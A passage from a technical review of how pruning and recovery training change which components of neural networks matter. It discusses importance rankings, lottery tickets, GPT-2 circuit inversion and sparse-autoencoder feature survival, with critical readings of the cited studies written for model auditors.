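The total is the same in both columns because both end with the two weights removed. Removing the second weight now raises the error by 1.805, compared with 0.5 in the intact network. The recovered error, only 0.095 above the original, does not reveal this change. Of the 1.305 increase, 0.9 comes from the absence of the first weight and would occur without any retraining. The other 0.405 arises because the second weight grew during retraining.

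Readjustment can also make a surviving weight less important. If the correlation between the two inputs is −0.9 instead of 0.9, they largely cancel. After the first deletion, readjustment shrinks the second weight to 0.1, and deleting that weight too raises the loss by only 0.005.

In the first example, removing either weight raises the loss by 0.095. The two resulting networks would be equally good, but the important weight in one would be missing from the other. Hassibi and Stork give a similar example with two weights of unequal size. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight and retraining enlarges the larger one, while their method deletes the larger and enlarges the smaller. The difference in error between the two results may be small.

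Optimal Brain Surgeon reports large off-diagonal Hessian entries in every problem it studied, but also removals that retraining could not repair. In a nine-weight network that had learned the XOR function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and further training never brought the error back to zero. The paper's own method deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. A failed recovery is therefore better evidence that a removed part mattered than a jump in loss just after pruning, provided the retraining was long enough.

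The formula is impractical for a whole large network, because $H$ has a trillion entries for a million weights. Engineers normally readjust the remaining weights with recovery training instead, which uses gradient descent and can move them much further than a quadratic approximation allows.

### Measured changes in rankings

Salim and colleagues measured how much pruning changes the importance rankings in Llama 3 models, apparently before any recovery training. They used two gradient-based scores to rank the surviving heads and MLP channels in both the dense and pruned models, then compared the rankings within each layer. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Units at the top and bottom of the ranking moved least.

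Some of this pattern may come from how it was measured. After 50% pruning, the remaining units are mostly ones that scored well to begin with, and correlations tend to be lower when the range of scores is narrower. A unit at the very top or bottom can also move in only one direction, which makes both ends look more stable.

In *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retraining separately. Their network predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They cut its channels from 256 to 128 and scored the remaining channels once just after pruning and again after retraining. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels stayed in the top 16, compared with the two expected by chance. Rankings from different amounts of calibration data had correlations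 above 0.999, so noise in the scores is unlikely to explain the changes in rank after retraining.

The top of that list was a good guide to the retrained network, but the order further down was less reliable. However, the scores come from multiplying each channel's activity by a gradient, not from ablation, and the network is very different from a language model.

In *Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the ranking of the surviving parts changes after recovery training. They reason that recovery training changes the weights, and therefore the activations and gradients that the scores depend on. This shows that the scores change, but they can all change without altering the ranking, and the paper reports no rank correlation.

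Their experiments give some indirect support to the idea that rankings change more under heavier pruning. They pruned a GPT-2 model that diagnoses faults in machine bearings from vibration data, removing layers first, then heads, then MLP channels, with recovery training and new scores after each stage. At 8.7-fold compression, this gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 72.0% when they chose everything to remove at once and 63.7% in the reverse order. At 1.8-fold compression, choosing everything at once worked best. However, the all-at-once version also had no recovery training between stages, which could explain its lower accuracy at 8.7-fold compression even if the original ranking was still right.

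Scores computed before pruning can predict the damage inaccurately without leading to a worse choice of channels. When Wang, Hu and colleagues masked 75% of the channels in one part of their network without retraining, the original scores predicted an average energy change of 37.5 units, but the actual change was 46.6. Scoring again after each small step gave a much more accurate prediction of 45.7, but masking the channels chosen that way did just as much damage.

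Which abilities recovery training restores also depends on its data. Salim and colleagues pruned a model by 50%, using maths problems to rate its parts, and it then scored 20% on maths and 31% on following instructions. Recovery training on general instructions raised the instruction-following score to 40%, while the maths score fell to 18%. An auditor therefore needs to know which text the recovery training used.

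### Removing a part or training without it

Ablation can make a component look about ten times as important as retraining does. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared the two methods in convolutional networks that label every position along a DNA sequence. Certain blocks let these networks use information from more distant positions. On simulated genomes, removing those blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training a network without them from the start lowered it by 4.2 points, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

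The difference comes mainly from the normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values. In these networks, they use the average and spread of values over the whole sequence, so every position receives a rough summary of the entire input. When labels come in long runs, that summary supplies most of the distant context the network needs. The long-range blocks contain some of these normalization layers, so ablating a block removes them too. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the summary from its remaining normalization layers.

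Tian tested this explanation by changing only the normalization. With types of normalization that pass no information between positions at inference, ablation hurt performance 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as retraining did. With normalization over the sequence, at the same level of difficulty, the ratio was 9.1 to 9.8.

Ablation and retraining can also give different trends. In a test that removed only the blocks with the longest reach, ablation suggested that harder tasks depended on those blocks far more. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

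Transformers usually normalise each token separately, so this particular tenfold gap should not appear in them, but the distinction between ablation and retraining still applies. Retraining without a part shows whether a different network could do the task without it, which is useful to someone designing the next model. An auditor wants to know what one finished network relies on, so the ablation figure is the relevant one, even when it is ten times larger than the retraining figure.

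### Whether equally good networks keep the same parts

If low loss showed which components matter, different searches for a good small network should keep roughly the same components. Researchers tested this in 2020 on BERT and translation models, which are small by current standards.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, with five random initializations of the final classification layer for each task. They removed heads and MLP blocks with low gradient scores as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They then compared the surviving "good" subnetwork with two others of the same size, a random one and a "bad" one made from the parts that pruning had removed. They reset all three to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again.

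The random subnetworks mostly did as well as the good ones, even though the researchers had given the good ones an advantage by choosing them on the same data they used for testing. Even the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, compared with 0.52 for a random subnetwork that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. But the bad subnetworks were not entirely bad, because the good ones usually held more than half the model and the researchers had to fill up the bad ones with some of the same parts.

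Individual weights were much less interchangeable. When the researchers pruned them by magnitude, good subnetworks did better than random ones, and bad ones did worst, averaging only 0.51.

The surviving heads also varied between the five random starts. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was between 0.15 and 0.32. Most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences could determine which ones survived. Survival also depended on what else the researchers removed. Pruning heads alone left 22% of them, but pruning heads and MLP blocks together left 49% of the heads, probably because the model relied more on its heads when it had fewer MLP blocks.

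Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and then fine-tuned the models. Their translation model had 144 heads. Removing 60% of them lowered BLEU by at most 0.15 on either of two language pairs, and even leaving just one head in each attention layer lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.6. They also compared keeping most heads in the layers that researchers had previously considered important with removing most heads there.

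| Heads removed | Change in BLEU, important layers favoured | Change in BLEU, important layers pruned most |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.53 | +0.34 |
| 40% | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| 50% | −0.08 | +0.26 |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| 75% | −0.61 | −0.74 |

Neither choice was consistently better, and scores varied by about 0.2 BLEU between random draws. The heads within each layer were chosen at random, so this tests which layers important heads tend to be in. It doesn't show whether removing a few specific heads would have lowered the score substantially.

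The location of the removed heads did matter in BERT. Removing all the heads from middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. Budhraja and colleagues also looked for heads that compensated more than others during fine-tuning and found none. The average change in attention weights differed by less than 10% between any two layers. But heads whose weights change equally may not change equally in importance, because a small change to one head can affect the output more than a larger change to another.

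### Equal in one test, unequal in another

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found similarly accurate subnetworks that behave very differently on unusual sentences. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then froze its weights. They ran twelve searches with different random seeds, each for half the model's heads and MLP blocks that would reproduce the full model's predictions with the rest mean-ablated. All twelve subnetworks came within about 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

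The researchers then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The subnetworks' accuracy on this type ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 50.2% here but 19.5% on sentences with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4% on the same two types. Subnetworks with similar scores on ordinary sentences had therefore lost different abilities.

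Despite these differences, the same nine heads appeared in all twelve subnetworks and in twelve sparser ones with 70% of the components removed. Twelve subnetworks chosen at random at that higher sparsity would almost never share even one head. The nine heads tend to attend to words that appear in both sentences, which supports the shortcut of treating overlapping sentences as if one followed from the other. On their own they do not handle the difficult sentences, but ablating them from the full model sharply lowered accuracy on those sentences too. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads build on the output of these nine.

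The twelve searches agreed on these heads, while the five BERT fine-tuning runs in the lottery-ticket study agreed only weakly. One likely reason is that Bhaskar and colleagues searched a single frozen model repeatedly, whereas each run in the other study produced a slightly different network. The pruning methods also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that particular heads are important in a given trained network, even if another training run would have made different heads important.

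### Random weights as winning tickets

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) take the idea of many winning tickets much further in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, but their work is easy to misread. They trained small Qwen2.5 language models by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. They updated only 1% of the weights, chosen at random, and tried 20 different selections. Nearly all of them did as well as training every weight, or better. Any two selections shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights.

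The other 99% of the weights kept their pretrained values, so nothing was pruned. The result shows that many different sets of weights can hold the changes this training makes, not that a random 1% of a model can work without the rest.

Adewuyi and colleagues' explanation is that this training changes the model's behaviour in only a small number of directions. For one model with 490 million weights, they estimate about 44 effective directions on one task. If each direction is spread over many weights, a random selection of far more than 44 weights can usually produce nearly the same change. In their experiments, performance fell sharply once they trained less than about 0.01% of the weights, which is still tens of thousands.

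Retraining may similarly be able to repair a pruned network through changes in different places. If so, where the weights changed most would be a poor guide to what the network now depends on. But repairing a badly damaged model is a different task from improving an intact one, and Adewuyi and colleagues did not test repair.

### What a winning ticket preserves

In ordinary networks, it is hard to tell what a winning ticket has in common with the dense network it came from. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies this in a network small enough to read directly. The network has one hidden layer and learns whether a logical formula is true. The formula consists of clauses of four variables and is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true.

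A hidden neuron can detect a clause by responding positively to all four of its variables. Neurons that lower the output instead respond positively to one variable and negatively to the other three. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes, and they can list which neurons carry which codes for each clause. They trained a dense network with 32 hidden neurons and kept half its first-layer weights, chosen with a score similar to Optimal Brain Surgeon's. They compared several ways of training the pruned network.

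| Network | Accuracy | Dense network's codes found on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 77.1% | – |
| Ticket, rewound to its initial weights | 76.7% | 53% |
| Random mask of the same size | 73.6% | 20% |
| Pruned, trained weights kept and retrained | 79.0% | 61% |

The rewound ticket almost matched the dense network while keeping only about half of its codes in the same neurons. The ticket recovered more of the codes when Bebchuk and Shavit counted a code as preserved if any neuron carried it. The set of codes therefore partly survives, though some codes move to different neurons. The random mask produced a network that was only three points less accurate but used a largely different arrangement of codes.

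In one run, the dense network scored 97.8%. Applying a mask that kept only a quarter of its trained first-layer weights reduced this to 72.5%. When the researchers applied the same mask to the untrained starting weights, the network scored 85.6%, and training raised this to 96.3%. The mask had selected a good set of connections, but their trained values worked badly without the deleted weights.

Bebchuk and Shavit present this as a model for studying tickets and do not claim it explains tickets in general. Still, it gives an auditor a reason to be careful with old findings. If a neuron no longer does what it did in the dense network, its function may have moved to another neuron instead of disappearing.

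### Interchangeable parts or settled roles

These results may mean that components are largely interchangeable, so there is little point in asking which ones matter. The random-pruning experiments are the strongest evidence for this reading. Heads that look important in one network can be removed, and fine-tuning restores most of the performance. The atomistic network showed a weaker form of the same effect. After retraining, random channel selection gave an energy error of 42.7 units, compared with 35.9 for the best scoring rule and 47.7 for magnitude pruning.

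The other reading is that each trained network has its own important components, though training could have given their functions to others. In the two-weight example, either weight can take over most of the other's function before pruning. Once one is removed and the other has grown to 1.9, the remaining weight is essential.

For an auditor, the second reading is better supported. Recovery after random pruning shows that many networks can do the job, but it doesn't show how the work is divided within any one of them. Researchers who looked inside a single network found definite differences between its parts, such as the nine heads shared by all of Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks. In the atomistic network, the channels with the highest scores mostly still ranked highest after retraining.

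A more direct test would prune one language model in several ways, retrain each version to the same loss, and then ablate its remaining heads one at a time. If the heads within each network were interchangeable, ablating any one of them would have roughly the same effect. If each network had its own important heads, ablating a few of them would have a much larger effect than ablating the rest, though not always the same few in every version. Salim and colleagues scored the surviving heads of pruned language models using gradients instead of ablation. Budhraja and colleagues retrained their models but did not ablate the surviving heads afterwards.

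Until someone runs that test, auditors should measure importance after the last round of training. The earlier scores are still useful for comparison, especially alongside scores from an unpruned copy given the same extra training. They also suggest where to look first after light pruning, when rankings have changed little. After heavy pruning or long recovery training, a head's low score in the dense network is weak evidence that it can be ignored in the pruned one.

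## Comparing the inside of a pruned language model with its original

An importance score measures how much a pruned network relies on a component, not what the component does. Many auditors will already have notes on the original network, such as which heads copy names or which internal features respond to medical text. Those notes apply to the pruned network only if these parts still do the same things after pruning. Auditors can test this by measuring the same parts in both networks on the same text.

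Some methods check the attention heads in a known circuit. Others compare whole layers or lists of learned features without assuming what the network uses them for. So far, these comparisons have shown large internal changes in badly damaged networks and smaller ones in networks that still perform well.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The usual test case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which work in roughly three steps:

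1. Several heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes the backup heads and two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers raise. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the right name kept 87% of its lead over the wrong one. They left the MLP blocks intact, so the test shows only that these heads are enough when the MLPs still work.

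The dense model's score depends on the prompts. It preferred the correct name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on another set. A comparison between the dense and pruned models therefore needs to use the same prompts for both.

### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum, so one can split the final logit difference between two names into one term per component. If component $c$ writes the vector $o_c$ at the last position, its term is

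$$D_c = \frac{1}{S}\,o_c^{\top}\,(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the output vectors of the two names and $S$ is LayerNorm's divisor on that input. (The formula leaves out LayerNorm's centring step and learned weights.) This method is called direct logit attribution. A head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to the logit of "John" gets a value of 1.5.

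A head's retention is its value in the pruned network divided by its value in the dense one. At 100% the head contributes as much as before, at 0% it contributes nothing, and a negative retention means its effect has reversed.

Attribution misses indirect effects. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that the name movers in the dense GPT-2 contribute +3.58 to the logit difference. The heads that detect the repeated name contribute almost nothing directly, although the name movers depend on them.

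### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching can measure those indirect effects. It uses a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key detail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising, the sufficiency test described earlier, copies a component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. Noising copies the component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and tests whether the original output was necessary.

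Noising and denoising find different parts. If either of two heads is enough for a task, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either restores the answer. If the task needs both heads, noising either breaks it, while denoising only one doesn't restore the answer. An auditor who expects backup heads should therefore use denoising as well as noising.

Path patching changes only what one component passes to another. It can help show whether a name mover has stopped copying names or still copies them but receives the wrong signal from the S-inhibition heads.

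To compare a pruned model with its original, researchers run the same activation patch in both and compare the effects. The prompt pairs and the metric must be the same in both, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the metric could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Similarity of whole layers

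When nobody has worked out a circuit, researchers can still compare the vectors that the two networks produce. Run both on the same tokens and put one layer's vectors in the rows of matrices $X$ (dense) and $Y$ (pruned), with each column shifted to have mean zero. A common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

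where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

CKA ignores rotations, so it would still be exactly 1 if two neurons swapped roles. The directions in which the vectors vary most also dominate the score, so a direction that matters only for refusals could change completely with little effect on it. For individual neurons, a stricter test is to correlate each neuron's activity in the dense network with its activity in the pruned one.

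### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied direct logit attribution, activation patching, path patching and CKA to GPT-2. They made twelve pruned models by removing either attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random, at 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity, and did not retrain them. On 300 sentences for the name task, the dense model was right 94.8% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 2.94. Its perplexity on a collection of simple children's stories was 11.54.

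| Removed | Sparsity | Perplexity | Accuracy on names | Mean logit difference | Name movers' retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 30% | 23.4 | 51.4% | 0.20 | 9.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 30% | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 | −30.8% |
| Neurons, at random | 30% | 102.1 | 35.6% | −0.90 | −8.5% |
| Heads, at random | 30% | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 | −8.9% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 50% | 41.2 | 45.7% | −0.20 | 0% |
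| Neurons, by magnitude | 50% | 262.3 | 33.7% | −1.32 | −10.9% |
| Neurons, at random | 50% | 300.5 | 38.2% | −0.50 | −4.0% |
| Heads, at random | 50% | 140.7 | 31.0% | −0.59 | −5.3% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 70% | 83.8 | 47.9% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 70% | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 | −4.4% |
| Neurons, at random | 70% | 1,126 | 47.9% | −0.04 | −1.2% |
| Heads, at random | 70% | 538.4 | 41.6% | −0.24 | −2.1% |

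Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe two kinds of failure. In circuit zeroing, pruning deletes the heads that write the answer. Their magnitude pruning scores heads by the size of their query weights, so it removes GPT-2's name movers, whose query weights are small. At 50% sparsity, the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers all contribute exactly zero, and the model then chooses between the two names at close to chance.

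In circuit inversion, the heads survive but push towards the wrong name. After magnitude pruning removes 30% of the neurons, all 26 heads keep their original weights, but the name movers' contribution falls from +3.58 to −1.10. Two of them now give 65% and 60% of their attention to the repeated name, and only 5% and 12% to the right one. They still copy names, but usually the wrong one. An auditor who checked only that the heads were present would conclude that the circuit was intact.

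Pruning more neurons raises this model's accuracy, from 17.7% at 30% sparsity to 42.2% at 70%, because the signals fade and its choices move back towards chance. Randomly pruning heads produces a weaker inversion, apparently because it removes some of the earlier heads that guide the name movers but leaves some name movers in place.

In all twelve models, patching showed that the effect of the S-inhibition heads had weakened more than that of any other group, and the path from them to the name movers was damaged. But after magnitude pruning of neurons, patching detected less weakening at 70% sparsity than at 30%, although perplexity was far higher at 70%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to disruption so widespread that patching loses sensitivity.

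### What the inverted circuit shows about loss

At 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning of neurons has the second-best perplexity of the four methods, well ahead of random pruning of heads (74.6 against 140.1). But it has the lowest accuracy on the name task by a wide margin (17.7% against 36.4%). With 300 sentences, the sampling error in each accuracy is only two or three percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference between these two models.

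However, neither model has a good loss. A perplexity of 74.6 corresponds to a loss 1.87 nats above the dense model's, and even the least damaged of the twelve models is 0.71 nats above it. All twelve would fail any sensible limit on overall loss. The results show that loss can rank badly damaged models incorrectly, but they don't show that a model with a good loss can have a broken circuit.

Accuracy on this task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, which anyone testing the behaviour would notice. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also say that accuracy hides the inversion, but that could only be true of accuracy on other tasks. Circuit analysis adds an explanation of the failure, but the one they give has problems.

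They attribute the inversion to the removal of the largest neurons, which they say encode the names and positions that the heads need. But they describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest input weights, so this explanation can't be right if that description is accurate.

Damage to the first MLP block is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out this block alone reverses the sign of the logit difference in the dense model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's magnitude rule compares neurons across the whole network, so it may have removed far more than 30% of the neurons in an early block. Results from a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model give this idea some support. Its relative reconstruction error in layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 156 after magnitude pruning of neurons, but only to 0.69 after random pruning, which removed the same share from every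 layer. Restoring the first block's neurons and repeating the name test would show whether this is the cause.

The reversed name movers also account for only part of the wrong answers. Multiplying each group's original contribution by its retention gives −1.10 for the name movers, −0.51 for the backups, +0.48 for the negative name movers and +0.08 for the S-inhibition heads. These add up to −1.05, but the model's mean logit difference was −2.48. More than half of the difference in favour of the wrong name therefore came from elsewhere, perhaps the remaining MLP neurons.

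Each random variant comes from a single draw. Removing 50% of heads at random gave almost the same perplexity as removing 30% (140.7 against 140.1), which suggests that the result depends heavily on which heads are drawn. Another draw at 30% might have given a much lower perplexity, and loss might then have ranked the two models correctly.

CKA did slightly better than perplexity at 30% sparsity, where it was lowest for the inverted model (0.70, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the others). At 50% sparsity, the model with randomly pruned heads had the second-highest CKA but the lowest accuracy.

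A more informative experiment would prune GPT-2 lightly enough to keep its perplexity near 11.5, or retrain it after pruning to bring its perplexity back to about that level, and then measure the name movers again. If they had reversed in that model, it would have a good loss despite a broken circuit.

### The greater-than task

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment on a second behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found that MLP blocks 8 to 11 do most of the comparison, using the start year that seven attention heads pass to them. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received a year ending in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

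The dense model's accuracy in the pruning study was 94.0%. It fell as follows:

| Removed | 30% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Heads, at random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Removing neurons did the most damage, as expected if MLP blocks do the comparison. Perplexity is an even worse predictor of accuracy here than on the name task. At 30% sparsity, randomly pruning heads gave the highest perplexity of the four methods but the second-best accuracy, while pruning neurons by magnitude gave the second-lowest perplexity and almost no correct answers.

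The analysis of individual heads is less useful. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat six heads as the greater-than circuit, but only two of them appear in the circuits that Hanna and colleagues describe. Two others are the negative name movers from the name task. Claims about how the circuit reroutes after pruning depend on this choice of heads, but the accuracy figures don't.

### Matching features between two networks

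Most behaviours have no published circuit. Sparse autoencoders offer a broader comparison because they produce a long list of features for any layer. An autoencoder approximates each residual-stream vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k(x)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is a learned direction and $z_k(x)$ is its strength on that token, which is zero for most features. A feature is the direction together with the tokens on which it fires.

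One can compare a dense and a pruned network by training an autoencoder on each and looking for pairs of features with similar directions. A common rule requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A stricter rule also requires each feature to be the other's closest match.

Two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 92% of features in a small dictionary and 55% in a large one. A match rate between dense and pruned networks therefore means little without the match rate between two autoencoders trained on the dense network with different seeds.

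Matched directions may also affect a model's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed the matching feature found by an autoencoder trained with another seed. Li counted the pair as equivalent if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of pairs passed.

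A feature can point the same way as its match but fire on different tokens. Within the layer itself, Li shows that the squared difference between what two features add, relative to the first feature's squared size, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their firing agrees, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.5$ have an error of 1.05. That is slightly worse than using no replacement at all, which would give 1.0, even though their directions are almost identical.

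### Which features survive pruning

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) matched features between three language models, each with one to two billion parameters, and their pruned versions. They pruned individual weights by magnitude or with Wanda, without retraining. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

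| Model and sparsity | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 93.8 | 286 | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 333 | 822 | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 2,359 | 489 | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 2,583 | 53.1 | 51.1% | 71.1% |

In Gemma 3 at 20% and 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning gives better perplexity than Wanda, but Wanda does better on feature survival. (Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently had better perplexity, but their figures for this model contradict that.) In Llama, Wanda does better on both measures.

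The Gemma perplexities are hard to trust, though. Before pruning, they were 64.2 for Gemma 3 and 410 for the larger Gemma 2, compared with 17.7 for Llama. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the short 256-token contexts may partly explain Gemma 2's figure, but changing the context had a far smaller effect on GPT-2-large in the Hugging Face example. The apparent conflict between loss and feature survival comes from a model with a suspect baseline and doesn't appear in Llama, the only model whose baseline looks normal.

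Rare features survived pruning best, which is their most surprising result. They sorted the dense model's features into five groups by how often they fired. In Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features share many weights, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

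The autoencoders' training may explain much of this. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features by the same matching rule, yet those trained on the dense and pruned models shared well over half at low sparsity. A pruned model can't resemble the dense model more closely than the dense model resembles itself, so something else must have raised the match rate. The comparisons used seed 0 as the reference, which apparently means both autoencoders started from the same random weights.

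A shared start could favour rare features in particular, because a feature that seldom fires receives few training updates and may stay near its starting direction in both autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they changed the seed. Features that failed to reappear fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Matching a dense model's autoencoder with a pruned model's autoencoder from another seed would help separate the two explanations. Until then, an auditor shouldn't assume that rare features are safe, especially because compressed models tend to lose rare facts first.

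Borobia and colleagues also tested whether features that survive pruning matter more, and concluded that survival does not predict importance. They removed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. The two groups had almost the same effect, 0.695 and 0.696 in the dense Gemma 3, and never differed by more than 1.2%.

That test may have been unable to find a difference. It replaced the model's real vectors with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus one feature, then compared the predictions with the original ones. In Gemma 3, the reconstruction left 37% of the variance unexplained even with every feature included. Most of the measured change may come from that error, which is the same whichever feature is removed. The test also measured only the last token of each of 64 prompts, where many rare features would have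 been inactive.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing many features at once. Removing stable features raised the loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Their result concerns different seeds, not pruning, but it suggests that features that reappear reliably tend to matter more.

Auditors may prefer to keep using an autoencoder trained on the dense model because it needs no new training. Borobia and colleagues found that Google's published autoencoder for Gemma 3 left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained after Wanda removed half the weights, up from 1.1%. But the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features still function as they did before pruning, since an old autoencoder can reconstruct a broken model's vectors quite accurately.

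### Networks that still perform well

Older studies give better evidence about the preservation claim because their pruned networks had almost fully recovered. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 with the lottery-ticket procedure. They called a unit interpretable if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with a labelled concept, such as a colour, an object or a type of scene.

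Accuracy matched the original network's as long as at least 16.8% of the weights remained. The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048 examined, also held steady until that point, then fell along with accuracy. In this case, good performance was a reliable sign that the number of interpretable units had stayed about the same.

Individual units were less stable. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept, so only about 56% of the original labels were still correct. Rewinding let each network retrain almost from the start, which gave units more opportunity to change roles than ordinary fine-tuning would. Frankle and Bau did not report how many labels would change if the dense network were retrained in the same way, so pruning may not have caused all of the change.

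*Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers* (2020) describes a gentler way to prune an English-to-German translation model. After each round of pruning, the researchers kept the trained weights and restarted the learning-rate schedule. At 66% sparsity, the model scored 27.61 BLEU, compared with 27.77 before pruning.

The pruned model's neurons still largely matched their originals. In a slightly sparser version of the pruned model, 99.8% of the dense model's neurons correlated most strongly with their own counterparts. The correlations had weakened, more so in the upper layers, and averaged 0.71 in the last decoder layer. Attention patterns hardly changed in most layers, but in the encoder's first layer their similarity to the original was 0.62.

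The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic labels from the encoder's vectors. Most results stayed about the same or improved, but probes became slightly worse at identifying the role of a preposition and at finding words that refer to the same thing. Accuracy on preposition roles fell from 74.0% to 71.7%, and a larger probe did not restore it. BLEU, which measures translation quality, had barely changed by then, so the model had lost some information that BLEU did not reflect. But probes show only what information is available, and the dense model may never have used the lost information to translate.

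These two studies suggest that surviving parts often keep their roles while performance holds, especially when retraining starts from the trained weights. But a stable loss does not guarantee this. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a training method that shrinks the circuit behind a behaviour. It accepts a cut only if the model keeps both the behaviour and its held-out performance, and otherwise restores the previous state. The method can therefore change how a model produces a behaviour while barely affecting either measure.

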